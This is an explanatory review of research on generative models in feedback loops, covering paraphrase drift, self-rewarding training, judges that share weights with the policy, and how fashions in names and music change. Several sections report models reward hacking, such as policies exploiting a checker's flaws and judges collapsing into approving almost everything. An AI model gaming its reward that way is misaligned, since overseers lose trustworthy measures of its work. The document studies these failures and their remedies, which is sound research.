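Even a slight bias in each revision can add up to a large change over many revisions. Suppose a model rewrites a set of stories repeatedly, and each rewrite adds a lighthouse to 2% of the stories that lack one and removes it from 1% of those that have one. If no story has a lighthouse at the start, 2% have one after the first rewrite and about 64% after a hundred. The share eventually settles at 67%, and it would settle at the same level if every story had started with a lighthouse.

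An attractor can also be a cycle. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase sentences 15 times in a row. The models, all now old, soon alternated between two wordings. In a sentence about the filibuster, a "safeguard" to "prevent" a majority from dominating became a "protection" to "stop" it from overpowering, and then changed back.

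Researchers measured the similarity between each version and the one two steps earlier, where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B and 0.81 for GPT-4o, compared with about 0.32 between a single paraphrase and its source. A likely reason for this return to earlier wording is that the model must change the current text, and the most probable alternative is the wording it just replaced. When the researchers also showed the model the previous version and required something different from both, it cycled through three versions.

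Rotating between instructions, or between four different models, did not stop the cycle. Higher randomness made the versions differ more, but the cycle persisted until the text became nonsense. Similar cycles appeared when models polished, clarified or translated a text back and forth, so the result applies to ordinary editing too.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed 20 human texts along chains of 50 steps, in which a model rephrased the text, took inspiration from it or continued it. They tracked length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), and fitted the line

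final value = I + s × initial value

If s is between −1 and 1, repeated chains approach I / (1 − s), which is the position of the attractor. The attractor's strength is 1 minus the absolute value of s. For example, if I = 6 and s = 0.5, the attractor is at 12, and a text with a difficulty of 20 goes to 16 after one chain, 14 after two and 13 after three.

Looser tasks had stronger attractors, with the strongest for continuing a text and the weakest for rephrasing it. This suggests that an open request to improve a story leaves more room for drift than a request to correct its spelling. Of the four properties, toxicity had the strongest attractor and quickly fell to almost zero.

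This definition of strength can overstate convergence, because it measures only how little the end of a chain depends on its starting point. If the final lengths were completely random, s would be about 0 and the attractor would count as very strong, even though the texts had not converged. For toxicity, the final values did fall in a narrow range.

### Pictures that turn into lighthouses

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) alternated between an image generator and a model that described each picture in at most 50 words. Each description became the prompt for the next picture. They ran 700 series of 100 rounds, starting from 100 varied prompts and using seven levels of randomness. One series began with a prime minister reading strategy documents, moved to people reading in a library, and ended in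 a luxurious red room.

The final descriptions fell into 12 groups, including lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, city streets at night and palatial interiors. The exact number means little, since the clustering method always produces groups, and some were as broad as landscapes and animals. But similar scenes kept appearing from very different starting points, and other combinations of models also converged. The choice of describing model explained about 14% of the variation in how much the descriptions changed from step to step, compared with 0.2% for the choice of image generator.

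The short descriptions probably sped up the convergence, because the generator has to fill in whatever a description leaves out. *Learning How To Ask* (2024) found that a loop starting from the words "a happy day" drifted from a wedding to an ordinary garden walk, while one that started from a detailed picture stayed close to it. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) reported that successive pictures in a third loop became similar after a couple of rounds.

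People's retellings converge too. Hintze and colleagues cite experiments in which each person learned a mathematical relationship and taught it to the next. The chains tended to end in a rising straight line, whatever relationship the first person had learned.

### Defaults without a reward

None of these paraphrasing, retelling or picture loops contains a score, so the models have no reward to exploit, and their convergence is drift and homogenization rather than reward hacking. Where a loop ends up depends on what the models tend to produce from each input, so the outputs it converges on show the models' defaults.

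The defaults may still come partly from earlier training on rewards. Perez and colleagues compared two base models with versions trained to follow instructions and found that this training moved the attractor towards shorter texts and more difficult language.

A request to improve a text can have similar effects even without a score. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), GPT-4o repeatedly improved its own instructions, although nothing had gone wrong with them. About 30% of the distinct words in each version were new, but the length stayed roughly stable. The fiftieth version kept the previous version's eight-section structure and changed "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and "Innovative" to "Pioneering".

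Some of the decline in Pan and colleagues' essays may therefore have come from rewriting itself. GPT-3.5 changed "was howling" to "howled relentlessly" in a description of the wind, which could be an attempt to win marks for vivid detail or just its usual style. To separate these explanations, researchers could have the model rewrite a second set of essays five times with no judge, and ask people to mark those as well.

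### When self-critique helps

Self-critique works best on errors that a judge can identify, such as the grammar mistakes in the college essays. In another test by Xu and colleagues, models had to write a text using about 30 given concepts. GPT-3.5 included all of them in about 2% of its first attempts and about 20% after five rounds, although its estimate of its own progress rose faster. For images, *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) found that revising the prompt helped until it had fixed the main departures from the request, and that further rounds added little.

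Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and report that almost all the new revision systems they found base the criticism on something outside the model, such as running a program or looking up a source. When Tao and colleagues told models only whether their first answer to a reasoning question was right, accuracy was 1 to 7 percentage points higher than with unaided revision. For the weaker models, most of the benefit came from not changing right answers. Two of these models corrected only 17% of the answers they were told were wrong, when guessing among the other three options would have corrected 33%.

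Being able to reject a revision also helps. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), a model that always kept its latest revision became wordier, and its ninth revision beat its sixth only 40% of the time. When a judge could reject revisions, the fourth revision beat the original every time, though if a similar judge scored that comparison, some of those wins would reflect the judges' shared preferences.

Most of the improvement usually comes in the first few rounds. In *GIER* (2025), the share of relevant evidence that a model found for scientific claims rose by 8.3%, 5.4% and 1.7% in the first three rounds, hardly changed in the fourth and fell in the fifth. *LLM Review* (2026) had several copies of a model comment on one another's stories, and most aspects of quality peaked after three rounds. A model scored the stories, but its scores agreed closely with human scores in a separate check.

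A judge with a fresh context is easy to set up, and in the essay experiment it removed most of the inflation. A different judge can help more if it has information the author lacks. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 feedback from a model that had access to the reference translation. The feedback marked the errors without correcting them, and the human score for the sentence about the mice rose from −11 to −1 in two revisions.

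A different judge without such knowledge may make the same mistakes. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studied models trained on their own verdicts. It found that a panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers that training had made convincing to the original judge, even though the panel's judges had to agree.

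## What happens when a model trains on its own judgements

In self-rewarding training, unlike in self-critique, the judge's mistakes affect the model's weights and carry over into the next round. Repeated training strengthens the effect of a score even if the score never changes. If the judge shares weights with the policy, training also changes the score.

### Why a fixed score has a growing effect

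If each round's policy becomes the reference model for the next and the reward stays the same, k rounds have the same effect as one round with β divided by k. After enough rounds, even a tiny difference in score can determine which outputs the model produces.

If the original model writes two stories equally often and their scores differ by 0.1, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that a rater would choose the higher-scoring one 52.5% of the time. With β = 0.1, each round multiplies the odds of the model writing that story rather than the other by e, so the model writes it 2.7 times as often after one round, 20 times as often after three and 148 times as often after five.

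The KL penalty does little to reveal this, because it measures only the divergence from the previous round's policy. Here that divergence falls from 0.11 in the first round to 0.005 in the fifth, because the policy starts the fifth round already writing the favoured story 98% of the time and can't move much further. By then the divergence from the original model has grown to 0.65, close to the maximum of 0.69 for a policy that never writes the other story. If the developer had kept the original model as the reference throughout, the odds of the favoured story would have stayed at 2.7 to 1 however many rounds they ran.

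### Training on the outputs people pick

A similar loop can arise without a reward model or a KL penalty. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from what users liked. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens if each new model generates the pictures for the next round of selection.

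If people choose from a very large set of a model's outputs each time, t rounds of retraining on their picks provably have the same effect as RLHF with β = 1/t. A smaller set slows the process. With four pictures to choose from, for example, no picture can become more than four times as likely in one round. With either set size, the average reward rises as long as the outputs' rewards differ, and the model eventually produces only outputs with the highest reward. Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions relative to each other, so if two styles share that reward, retraining eliminates neither.

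Ferbach and colleagues also trained a generator on small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as planes. The reward was a classifier's confidence in its own answer, whatever the object was. Although this reward wasn't meant to favour any kind, the proportions of each kind in the generator's output became more and more uneven, apparently because the classifier was more confident about some kinds than others. When real photographs made up two thirds of the training data in every round, the proportions stayed roughly even and the reward still rose before levelling off.

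They also proved that real data can limit how far the model moves. If λ is the ratio of selected outputs to real data and K is the number of outputs people choose from, the KL divergence from the real data never exceeds −log(1 − λ(K − 1)), provided λ is below 1/(K − 1). When people choose from four pictures, the proof applies only if selected outputs make up less than a quarter of the training data. A larger share might still be safe.

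### Selection by people who disagree

These results assume a single reward. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) instead picked one of two rewards at random to decide each selection. They proved that under certain conditions the model then keeps producing outputs that each reward favours, even without real data.

Suppose readers who score story A two points above story B make 60% of selections, and readers who score B two points above A make the other 40%. If everyone chooses from a large set, the update formula implies that A's share settles at about 63%. A single Bradley–Terry score fitted to everyone's choices would slightly favour A, and repeated training on that score would eliminate B. But if A's readers make 90% of selections, B disappears even when each reader chooses separately. B would keep a share of about 6% if each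 group preferred its favourite by three points instead of two. Separate selection therefore protects minorities that are large enough or have strong enough preferences.

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) instead models disagreement as fluctuation around one common reward. It also finds that training on selected outputs alone converges, and that without the fluctuations it converges to the same limit Ferbach and colleagues found.

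People's preferences may also change during training. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume that preferences move towards whatever the model produces. Under this assumption, if the model trains only on selected outputs, an output with a large enough initial lead takes over and people come to prefer it, so the result depends on the starting point. With enough reference data in every round, the loop reaches the same mixture wherever it starts.

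### Replacing old data or adding to it

Variety can also fall without any selection. A finite sample of a model's outputs misses some of the rare ones, and a new model trained on that sample will produce them less often or not at all. These losses accumulate if each round's outputs replace the previous training data, but stay limited if developers keep the old data and add to it.

Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, set out both cases for a simple model that fits a normal distribution to n samples per round. With replacement, the variance shrinks to zero. With accumulation, the average variance levels off at a fraction of its original value:

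sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

For n = 200, this is about 99%.

Adding a step that keeps only the samples closest to a fixed target made the variance shrink to zero, even with accumulation. The variance fell as a power of the number of rounds, quickly at first and then more slowly. The paper mainly addresses hospitals and banks that check synthetic data against their own small collections, but the same mathematics describes selection towards a preferred style.

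Ferbach and colleagues found that real data keeps the loop stable, but they add a fixed share of it in every round. Qiao and colleagues include real data only at the start, so its share of the growing collection shrinks towards zero. This difference explains why their results seem to conflict. Keeping old data slows the narrowing that selection causes, while adding a fixed share of real data in every round can limit how far it goes.

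Developers who collect data from the web may be unable to tell which texts are real. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) studies data accumulation in that situation, again with normal distributions, and concludes that variety can survive even as the share of real data approaches zero. This result is reassuring about variety lost at random, but it is less relevant when a developer deliberately keeps the outputs that a judge likes.

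### Self-rewarding language models

In the loops above, the reward comes from people or a separate model. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the policy supply its own reward. They hoped to avoid a limit of ordinary RLHF, where the reward model is frozen and can't improve as the policy does.

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" started with Llama 2 70B, now a very old model, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to judge answers. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times on a five-point scale. Direct preference optimization with β = 0.1 then trained the model to prefer the answer with the highest average score over the one with the lowest. The resulting model wrote and judged the answers for the next round.

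| | Fine-tuned model | After one self-rewarding round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Match with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The answers improved according to both GPT-4 and a small blind comparison by the researchers themselves. The model also seemed to become a slightly better judge, as the share of pairs on which it matched human rankings rose by three points over the two self-rewarding rounds. Earlier training on judging examples, which the researchers had filtered using human rankings, had raised that share by 13.6 points from 65.1%.

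The answers also became 2.3 times as long. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have raised the win rate, and that they had not established whether reward hacking could occur in their loop. The judge's instructions also favoured a particular style, since an answer could earn the fourth point only if it was "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective". That may be sensible for a chatbot but would be odd for a short story.

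Despite its name, the loop was also not fully closed. A different model, Claude 2, compared successive checkpoints to determine when to stop training, and a fixed model wrote the new prompts. These choices may have helped keep the model from drifting, and three versions are too few to show what would happen over many more iterations.

### What later work found

According to *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), the winning and losing answers in self-rewarding training become more alike over successive rounds, until their difference provides almost no training signal. The proposed remedy is to take losing answers from the original model and use a temporary, more advanced model to help choose the winners. This restores the difference, but presumably also pushes the model being trained away from its starting point.

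Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a theory of the method's success. In place of a written verdict, they use the logarithm of the probability that the model gives its own answer. With this reward, the ideally trained policy after round k is

πₖ(y | x) ∝ πₖ₋₁(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and πₖ₋₁ is the policy from the round before. With β = 1, every round squares the probabilities and rescales them. A model that tells three jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time would tell the first one 66% of the time after one round, 87% after two and 98% after three. If the reward had stayed fixed at the original log-probabilities, the first joke would have reached only 87% after three rounds. Updating the judge speeds up the narrowing because the judge becomes more confident along with the policy.

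Fu and colleagues prove that repeated rounds of training can overcome a poor start. But in their theory, an update fails if the model gives its own most likely answer a probability of one half or less. Success therefore means settling on the answer the model already favoured. This can be useful in mathematics if the most likely answer is usually right, but it makes a model's jokes more alike.

Training on a judge's preferences can also change a model's style in unexpected ways. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) describes attempts to make a model's writing sound more like speech, with a language model judging pairs of answers. The judge chose the shorter answer in 68% of the pairs with consistent verdicts, and the tuned model's answers became far too short. Even when the answers in every pair differed by at most 30 characters, the tuned answers shrank to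 170 characters, because colloquial wording tends to be brief.

Training the model partly to imitate examples brought the average length back to 213 characters, within the intended range, and kept the spoken style. Tripling the weight on imitation also corrected the length but lost the style. Yuan and colleagues' answers grew longer, while this model's grew shorter, so length doesn't drift in the same direction in every loop with an AI judge.

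### When the generator and the judge share weights

The self-preference described in the previous section can occur even if the judge never changes. If the judge shares weights with the policy, training the policy may also alter the judge. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) separated the two effects in models that both generate and interpret images, and so can score their own pictures. They call it "self-verifier capture" when these scores rise while independently measured quality falls.

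The main experiment used a generator called Scale-RAE. The model judged whether each picture it made matched the prompt, and the reward was how strongly it tended to answer "yes". The judge used the weights being trained in one version and a frozen copy of the original weights in another. Any harm under the frozen judge must come from pictures that it scores too highly because of mistakes it already makes, while the judge whose weights are being trained could also get worse at judging.

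For comparison, Chen and Pan also ran both versions with a different reward, which measured how well the model could restore a picture after they added noise to it. The two rewards and two ways of connecting the judge gave four cases. They trained the same generator weights in each case and ran each case five times. The table shows the final variety of the pictures and the change in GenEval, the automatic test of whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right arrangement.

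| Reward | Judge's weights | Change in GenEval (points) | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to the prompt | Frozen | −7.6 | 0.91 |
| Match to the prompt | Shared | −9.4 | 0.85 |
| Restoring a noisy picture | Frozen | −0.3 | 0.60 |
| Restoring a noisy picture | Shared | −0.2 | 0.56 |

Freezing the judge did not prevent capture. In all five runs where a frozen judge scored how well pictures matched their prompts, the reward rose and the outside scores fell. The pictures still looked normal, but a cat that had been at the window turned to face the viewer, and a white truck became a van. The reward for restoring noisy pictures had almost the opposite effect, as variety fell sharply and GenEval scores hardly changed. Reward hacking and homogenization therefore occurred separately in the same generator.

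The larger fall with the shared judge suggests that training had damaged it, but the final scores reflect both this damage and exploitation. To test for damage more directly, Chen and Pan prepared pairs of good and bad pictures before training and had the judge rank them at every checkpoint. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the frozen judge's ranking score stayed at 0.812, while the shared judge's fell to 0.630. The training algorithm never directly adjusted the shared judge to give higher scores, so it changed only because it used the same weights as the generator.

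### How a frozen judge becomes out of date

A frozen judge can become unreliable because the pictures it scores change. Chen and Pan compared a frozen judge's scores with the average from three outside scorers, HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward. As the policy moved away from the original model, the correlation between the two rankings fell from 0.76 to 0.18. By the end, the judge's scores barely predicted which of the new pictures the outside scorers would prefer.

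Developers might try to solve this by periodically updating the judge. Chen and Pan tried this over five rounds of 2,000 steps each. Between rounds, they trained the judge on current pictures that it had labelled itself, then froze it again. Each update brought some improvement, but agreement soon fell again, and its peak declined from 0.50 to 0.19 over the five rounds. Although the pictures were current, their labels came from the judge whose reliability was in doubt.

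The outside scorers are learned models too. The audit cited by Xu found a racial bias in some scorers, including ImageReward. The fall from 0.76 to 0.18 therefore measures growing disagreement between models, and nobody checked it against human viewers. The fall in GenEval is separate evidence that the pictures matched their prompts less well, but GenEval doesn't measure beauty or originality.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes a similar loss of reliability outside image generation. One judge without access to reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a strong one. A judge tested before training can therefore look more reliable than it will be once the generator improves.

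### Repair with a few outside scores

To stop training from altering the judge, Chen and Pan let it change with the policy for the first 250 steps and then froze it. To correct the mistakes that remained, they replaced the judge's scores for about one picture in sixteen with scores from the three outside scorers, which served as external anchors.

In the full method, the locked judge scores each picture at several levels of added noise, so a fault in the judge that appears only on the finished picture can't earn it a high reward. A second copy of the judge keeps changing with the policy. When the two copies disagree strongly, the method sends the pictures that the changing copy overrates most to the outside scorers and uses their scores to adjust the other pictures' rewards. The table gives GenEval scores for Scale-RAE and a stronger generator, Show-o2.

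| Training | Pictures scored from outside | Scale-RAE | Show-o2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.495 | 0.730 |
| Locked judge alone | None | 0.449 | 0.694 |
| Locked judge with anchors | 1 in 16 | 0.544 | 0.755 |
| Full method | 1 in 16 | 0.602 | 0.792 |
| The three outside scorers alone | All | 0.515 | 0.743 |
| A separate judge of prompt matching | All | 0.560 | 0.768 |

Locking the judge removed 89% of the extra harm from shared weights, but both generators still ended up worse than before training. Both improved with the anchors. A stronger KL penalty could not replace the anchors, because settings that allowed the model to learn still lowered the outside scores, and stricter ones mostly prevented learning.

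Using the three outside scorers on every picture improved GenEval less than using them on one picture in sixteen, even though the scorers' own average rose far more than in any other run. These scorers measure general appeal as well as prompt matching, so a policy can raise their scores without drawing what the prompt describes. They corrected the judge when they scored a small share of the pictures, but on their own they were also an imperfect reward.

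The full method also beat a separate judge that assessed how well each picture matched its prompt. But part of the gain came from scoring pictures at several noise levels, so the anchors don't account for all of it.

### A judge that approves almost everything

Shared weights can cause a cruder failure in text. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained Command R7B, a small language model, to follow instructions such as using exactly three bullet points or avoiding a certain word. A language model turned each request into a checklist, and the reward was the share of items the judge marked as satisfied. A separate test, IFEval, used fixed rules to check whether the model had followed its instructions.

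When the policy judged its own answers with the same weights, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Dash and colleagues call this failure "always-yes collapse", in which the judge comes to approve almost every item. They give two reasons. First, the judge and the policy fail to notice the same mistakes, so the judge is most likely to overrate the mistakes that the policy tends to make. Second, training can raise the reward either by improving the answers or by making the judge more lenient, and nothing in the objective favours improvement. Once almost every answer gets full marks, the reward no longer distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

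Using the untrained model as a separate judge avoided this collapse but did not improve the score, which was 73.8% after 200 steps. With GPT-OSS-20B, a stronger outside judge, the score after 200 steps was 82.4%. A model's own judgement can therefore be too weak to help, even when training cannot corrupt it.

To stabilize the shared version, Dash and colleagues trained the judge on examples with known correct labels and on recent answers for which its repeated verdicts mostly agreed. They also penalized it for approving answers that had failed overall. The best version used eight verdicts per item and reached 77.0%. But the stabilized runs lasted only 100 steps, a quarter as long as the run that collapsed to 55.1%, so it's unclear whether they would have stayed stable for longer.

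Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a policy can exploit a judge's mistake matters more than how often the judge makes it. In one experiment they describe, a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the policy's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Another trigger, which fooled the checker only half the time, did no such damage because using it gave the policy too little advantage.

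### Coding agents that usefully rank their own attempts

Self-judgement can help if its role is limited. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents, models that search, edit and test software over many steps. The usual reward is 1 if the final program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. If every attempt at a task fails, the model learns nothing from them, even if one attempt found the bug and another searched the wrong files.

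Wu and colleagues had the current policy compare pairs of failed attempts at the same task and choose the one that had made more useful progress. They converted these choices into rewards between −0.15 and +0.15, so a failed attempt always earned less than a successful one, which still received 1. When judging, the policy also saw a correct solution, which it did not see while attempting the task.

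After 400 training steps, Qwen3-14B solved 34.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, compared with 32.1% for a model trained on test results alone. On a second benchmark, it solved 8.1% and the other model solved 6.3%. The larger Qwen3-32B improved on the first benchmark from 34.4% to 35.5% after 270 steps, a gain small enough to be chance. Random rewards of the same size did not reproduce the benefit, so the content of the judgements seems to have mattered.

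This judge also shared weights with the policy, yet Wu and colleagues report no collapse. Several safeguards probably helped. The tests decided which attempts passed, and the correct solution gave the judge information the policy lacked. The judge also had to choose between attempts at the same task, so becoming more lenient towards all of them would not raise their rewards. The researchers didn't remove these safeguards one at a time, so it is unclear which were necessary.

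### How much of the evidence concerns taste

Only some of this research is about taste, and the clearest case is the attempts to make a model sound more like speech. Yuan and colleagues' experiment included writing among many other requests, and on another test graded by GPT-4, their model's scores rose more for writing and the humanities than for mathematics, coding and reasoning. Outside self-judging loops, the creature words that spread through OpenAI's reused training data show that a stylistic habit can survive from one model to the next. The proofs about repeated selection apply to any reward, including one based on taste, but they assume ideal training. Ferbach and colleagues tested theirs with classifiers and simple geometric rewards.

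The findings about capture, over-approval and useful self-ranking come from tasks whose answers are easier to check. Chen and colleagues' survey concludes that self-training works when answers can be checked, as in mathematics and programming, and degrades otherwise. Yuan and colleagues report larger gains in writing, but this does not necessarily contradict the survey, since GPT-4 may share the trained model's bias toward long answers.

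A judge of taste that shares weights with the policy is likely to change as the policy trains, because updates to the shared weights can alter its judgements on any subject. This change would be harder to notice because, although GenEval can detect that a requested truck is missing from an image, no automatic test can tell whether a judge's idea of good prose has changed. Comparing stories in pairs would prevent the judge from approving everything, but the judge could still gradually come to prefer shorter sentences or stories with more lighthouses.

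The coding experiment suggests a way to limit this risk. Readers could decide which stories are clearly better, and the model could make small distinctions among stories that they rated about equally. None of these studies tested this with fiction. Fiction would also be harder than software, because a program's tests return the same result every time, while readers disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier ratings.

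## How human taste changes, and what a fixed reward misses

Readers' standards change too. People can admire a literary device in one decade and find it dated in the next, usually without anyone having decided on the change. A reward model learns from choices people made during one period, and its scores reflect those preferences until a developer retrains it. How much this matters depends on why taste changes. Researchers have mostly studied this using first names, music and dog breeds, which have long historical records.

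### Imitation and opposition

The sociologist Georg Simmel argued in a 1904 essay that fashion comes from two opposing wishes, to resemble other people and to stand apart from them. Lower classes copy the style of the upper class, which then drops that style for a new one, and the copying starts again.

Klimek, Kreuzbauer and Thurner (2019), in *Fashion and art cycles are driven by counter-dominance signals of elite competition*, tested this idea on a public database of almost eight million albums. They described each of 422 musical styles by the instruments on its albums and measured its popularity by its share of new releases. Over five-year intervals, less popular styles became more like the most popular ones, as Simmel would expect. But they found no sign that the leaders then moved to a new style to escape their imitators, except in folk music.

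The styles that grew fastest had less in common with the current favourites than randomly chosen unpopular styles did. Klimek and colleagues conclude that outsiders replace an established group by adopting a style that opposes it. Cheaper synthesizers and drum machines could also explain some of the contrast, such as that between house music and soul. The data also cover what musicians released, which may differ from what listeners liked. Still, if new favourites tend to differ from current ones, a score learned from current favourites will probably underrate the new ones.

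### Random copying

The simplest explanation of fashion doesn't involve preferences. The anthropologist Alexander Bentley and colleagues used a model in which each new parent copies the name of a randomly chosen baby or, occasionally, invents one. In this model, chance alone makes a few names very common and eventually replaces them with others. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*, a review of this research, reports that Bentley's group compared such models with records of first names, dog breeds, song charts and keywords in scientific papers, and concluded that chance plays an important part.

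Critics replied that other processes can produce the same distribution of popularity. In *You Name It*, Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues (2012) found that the overall distribution of first names resembles the result of random copying, but that the rises and falls of individual names are mostly predictable. They compare them to an infection with delay and memory.

*Inferring processes of cultural transmission* (2017) found another mismatch in South Australian baby names, where random copying predicted too few extremely common names and too many of middling popularity. A bias against new names could explain the pattern better. Chance probably contributes to fashion, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason names change.

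### Ratchets and the pressure for novelty

Other explanations place the causes of change within a style itself. In *A Matter of Taste* (2000), the sociologist Stanley Lieberson described a ratchet in which fashion tends to keep changing in the same direction, because a new fashion has to differ from the current one, but a return to what people have just abandoned looks old-fashioned. Skirts, for example, get shorter every few years until they can't get much shorter. Lieberson found that first names also change in small steps, with many new names built from sounds that are already popular. He argued that such internal processes explain much of what people attribute to celebrities or historical events.

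British records contain many names that are small variations on familiar ones. *Network analysis of the social and demographic influences on name choice* lists Abbiegayle, Abygayle and Abbygael, each of which appeared in only one year of a two-decade dataset, as did about 4% of all names in it. Parents who chose these spellings seem to have wanted something distinctive but recognizable, although we can't determine their reasons from the spellings alone.

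The psychologist Colin Martindale proposed a stronger pressure toward change in *The Clockwork Muse* (1990). Audiences get used to a level of surprise, so each generation of artists must be more surprising than the last to have the same effect. Poets might use increasingly far-fetched comparisons until the style offers few new ones, and then change the style. Martindale counted words in several centuries of poetry and found that the wording became steadily less predictable, while dreamlike vocabulary rose and fell in waves. Changes in the language and in who could publish may have affected the counts, so the counts are only indirect evidence that boredom drives change.

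### Popularity and speed

If people avoid what has become common, a name should grow more slowly as it becomes more popular. *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture* (Newberry and Plotkin, 2021) measured this effect using the names of 245 million Americans. Names given to about 1 in 10,000 babies grew by an average of 1.4% a year, while names given to more than 1 in 100 shrank by 1.6%. France, Norway and the Netherlands had similar patterns. Biblical names did better than others at every level of popularity, so a name can have a lasting advantage and still grow more slowly as it becomes common.

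Popularity alone can't explain why a dog breed booms and then declines, because the same breed may grow at a given level of popularity in one decade and shrink at that level in another. Newberry and Plotkin reproduced such cycles by assuming that people prefer novelty. In their simulation, each new breed starts out slightly more attractive than the one before, and an average advantage of about 1% a year matched American dog registration records.

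Jonah Berger and Gaël Le Mens found in *How adoption speed affects the abandonment of cultural tastes* (2009) that names which catch on quickly also die out quickly. According to National Geographic's *Baby names suggest that cultural trends are abandoned more readily*, their study used more than 2,570 French names and 1,000 American ones, and a name that rose 10% faster than another also fell about 12.5% faster. Charlene, Tricia and Kristi all peaked at about 1 in 500 American girls, but Tricia and Kristi rose and fell more sharply than Charlene.

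Berger and Le Mens also asked 661 expecting parents about 30 names. The parents were less willing to use names that had recently risen quickly in popularity, mainly because they expected them to be fads. They were reacting to a trend, and a reward model given only two texts has no information about trends.

Studies of fashion can mislead if they include only things that were once popular. Denrell and Kovács (2015), in *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions*, followed 662,868 words that first appeared in *The New York Times* archive in 1990 or later, most of which never caught on. In simulations, analyzing only the items that rose and fell could make past growth seem to cause further growth when it had no effect. A list of famous AI mannerisms has the same weakness, because it leaves out the phrases that models overused without anyone noticing.

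### How popularity feeds itself

People also choose things because others have chosen them. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, measured this with 14,341 participants, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. Each of the others belonged to one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. All download counts started at zero.

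Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that saw no counts, and a song could do well in one world and badly in another. When the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity, which made the counts harder to ignore, success became even more unequal and less predictable. The songs that did best without social influence rarely did very badly with it, and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible.

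*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up experiment with 12,207 people, reversed the songs' popularity rankings. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, but not for the market as a whole.

These results matter for reward models trained on public votes, such as the one Fein and colleagues built from Reddit upvotes. A story may win partly because it got a few early votes. If that luck has nothing to do with the text, it adds noise, which a large dataset can mostly average out. But if early voters all favour a currently popular type of ending, later voters may amplify their preference, and the reward model will learn that this type of ending is good.

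Citations would cause a similar problem for a judge of research ideas. A developer could train a model to predict which of two papers received more citations, then use its predictions to reward another model for proposing ideas. Citation counts are public, and researchers often find papers through other papers' references, so an early lead can grow. Comparing papers from the same field and year would remove the advantage of older papers, but a paper could still win because its topic was fashionable within the field.

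A judge trained to predict citations might keep rewarding a topic after so many groups had worked on it that little remained to discover. Testing the judge on newer papers would show whether its predictions had become outdated. But accurate predictions would not prove that it recognizes good ideas, because the newer citations would also reflect fashion. To test that, researchers would need another measure of value, such as whether the results hold up in later experiments.

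### What exposure does to liking

People often come to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, even if they don't remember seeing them. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. In 2003 the psychologist James Cutting tested whether this effect helps famous paintings stay famous. He matched 66 Impressionist pictures with 66 similar ones by the same artists, and counted how often each had appeared in books in Cornell University's libraries. Students preferred the more frequently printed picture of a pair 59% of the time, although they recognized fewer than 3% of the pictures.

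Publishers may print better pictures more often, which could explain this result without any effect of exposure. Cutting therefore showed another class the less printed picture of each pair four times during a term and the more printed one only once. This class chose the more printed picture 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the same pairs in the earlier class. The pictures' quality can't explain the drop, although other differences between the classes might have contributed.

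Repeated exposure can also make people like something less. *How do you know if ‘bad’ art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which people repeatedly saw paintings by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian artist, or Thomas Kinkade, an American painter whom critics have mocked for sentimentality. After the exposure, people liked Kinkade's paintings less, but not Millais's. The University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it* reports that they liked Millais's paintings more.

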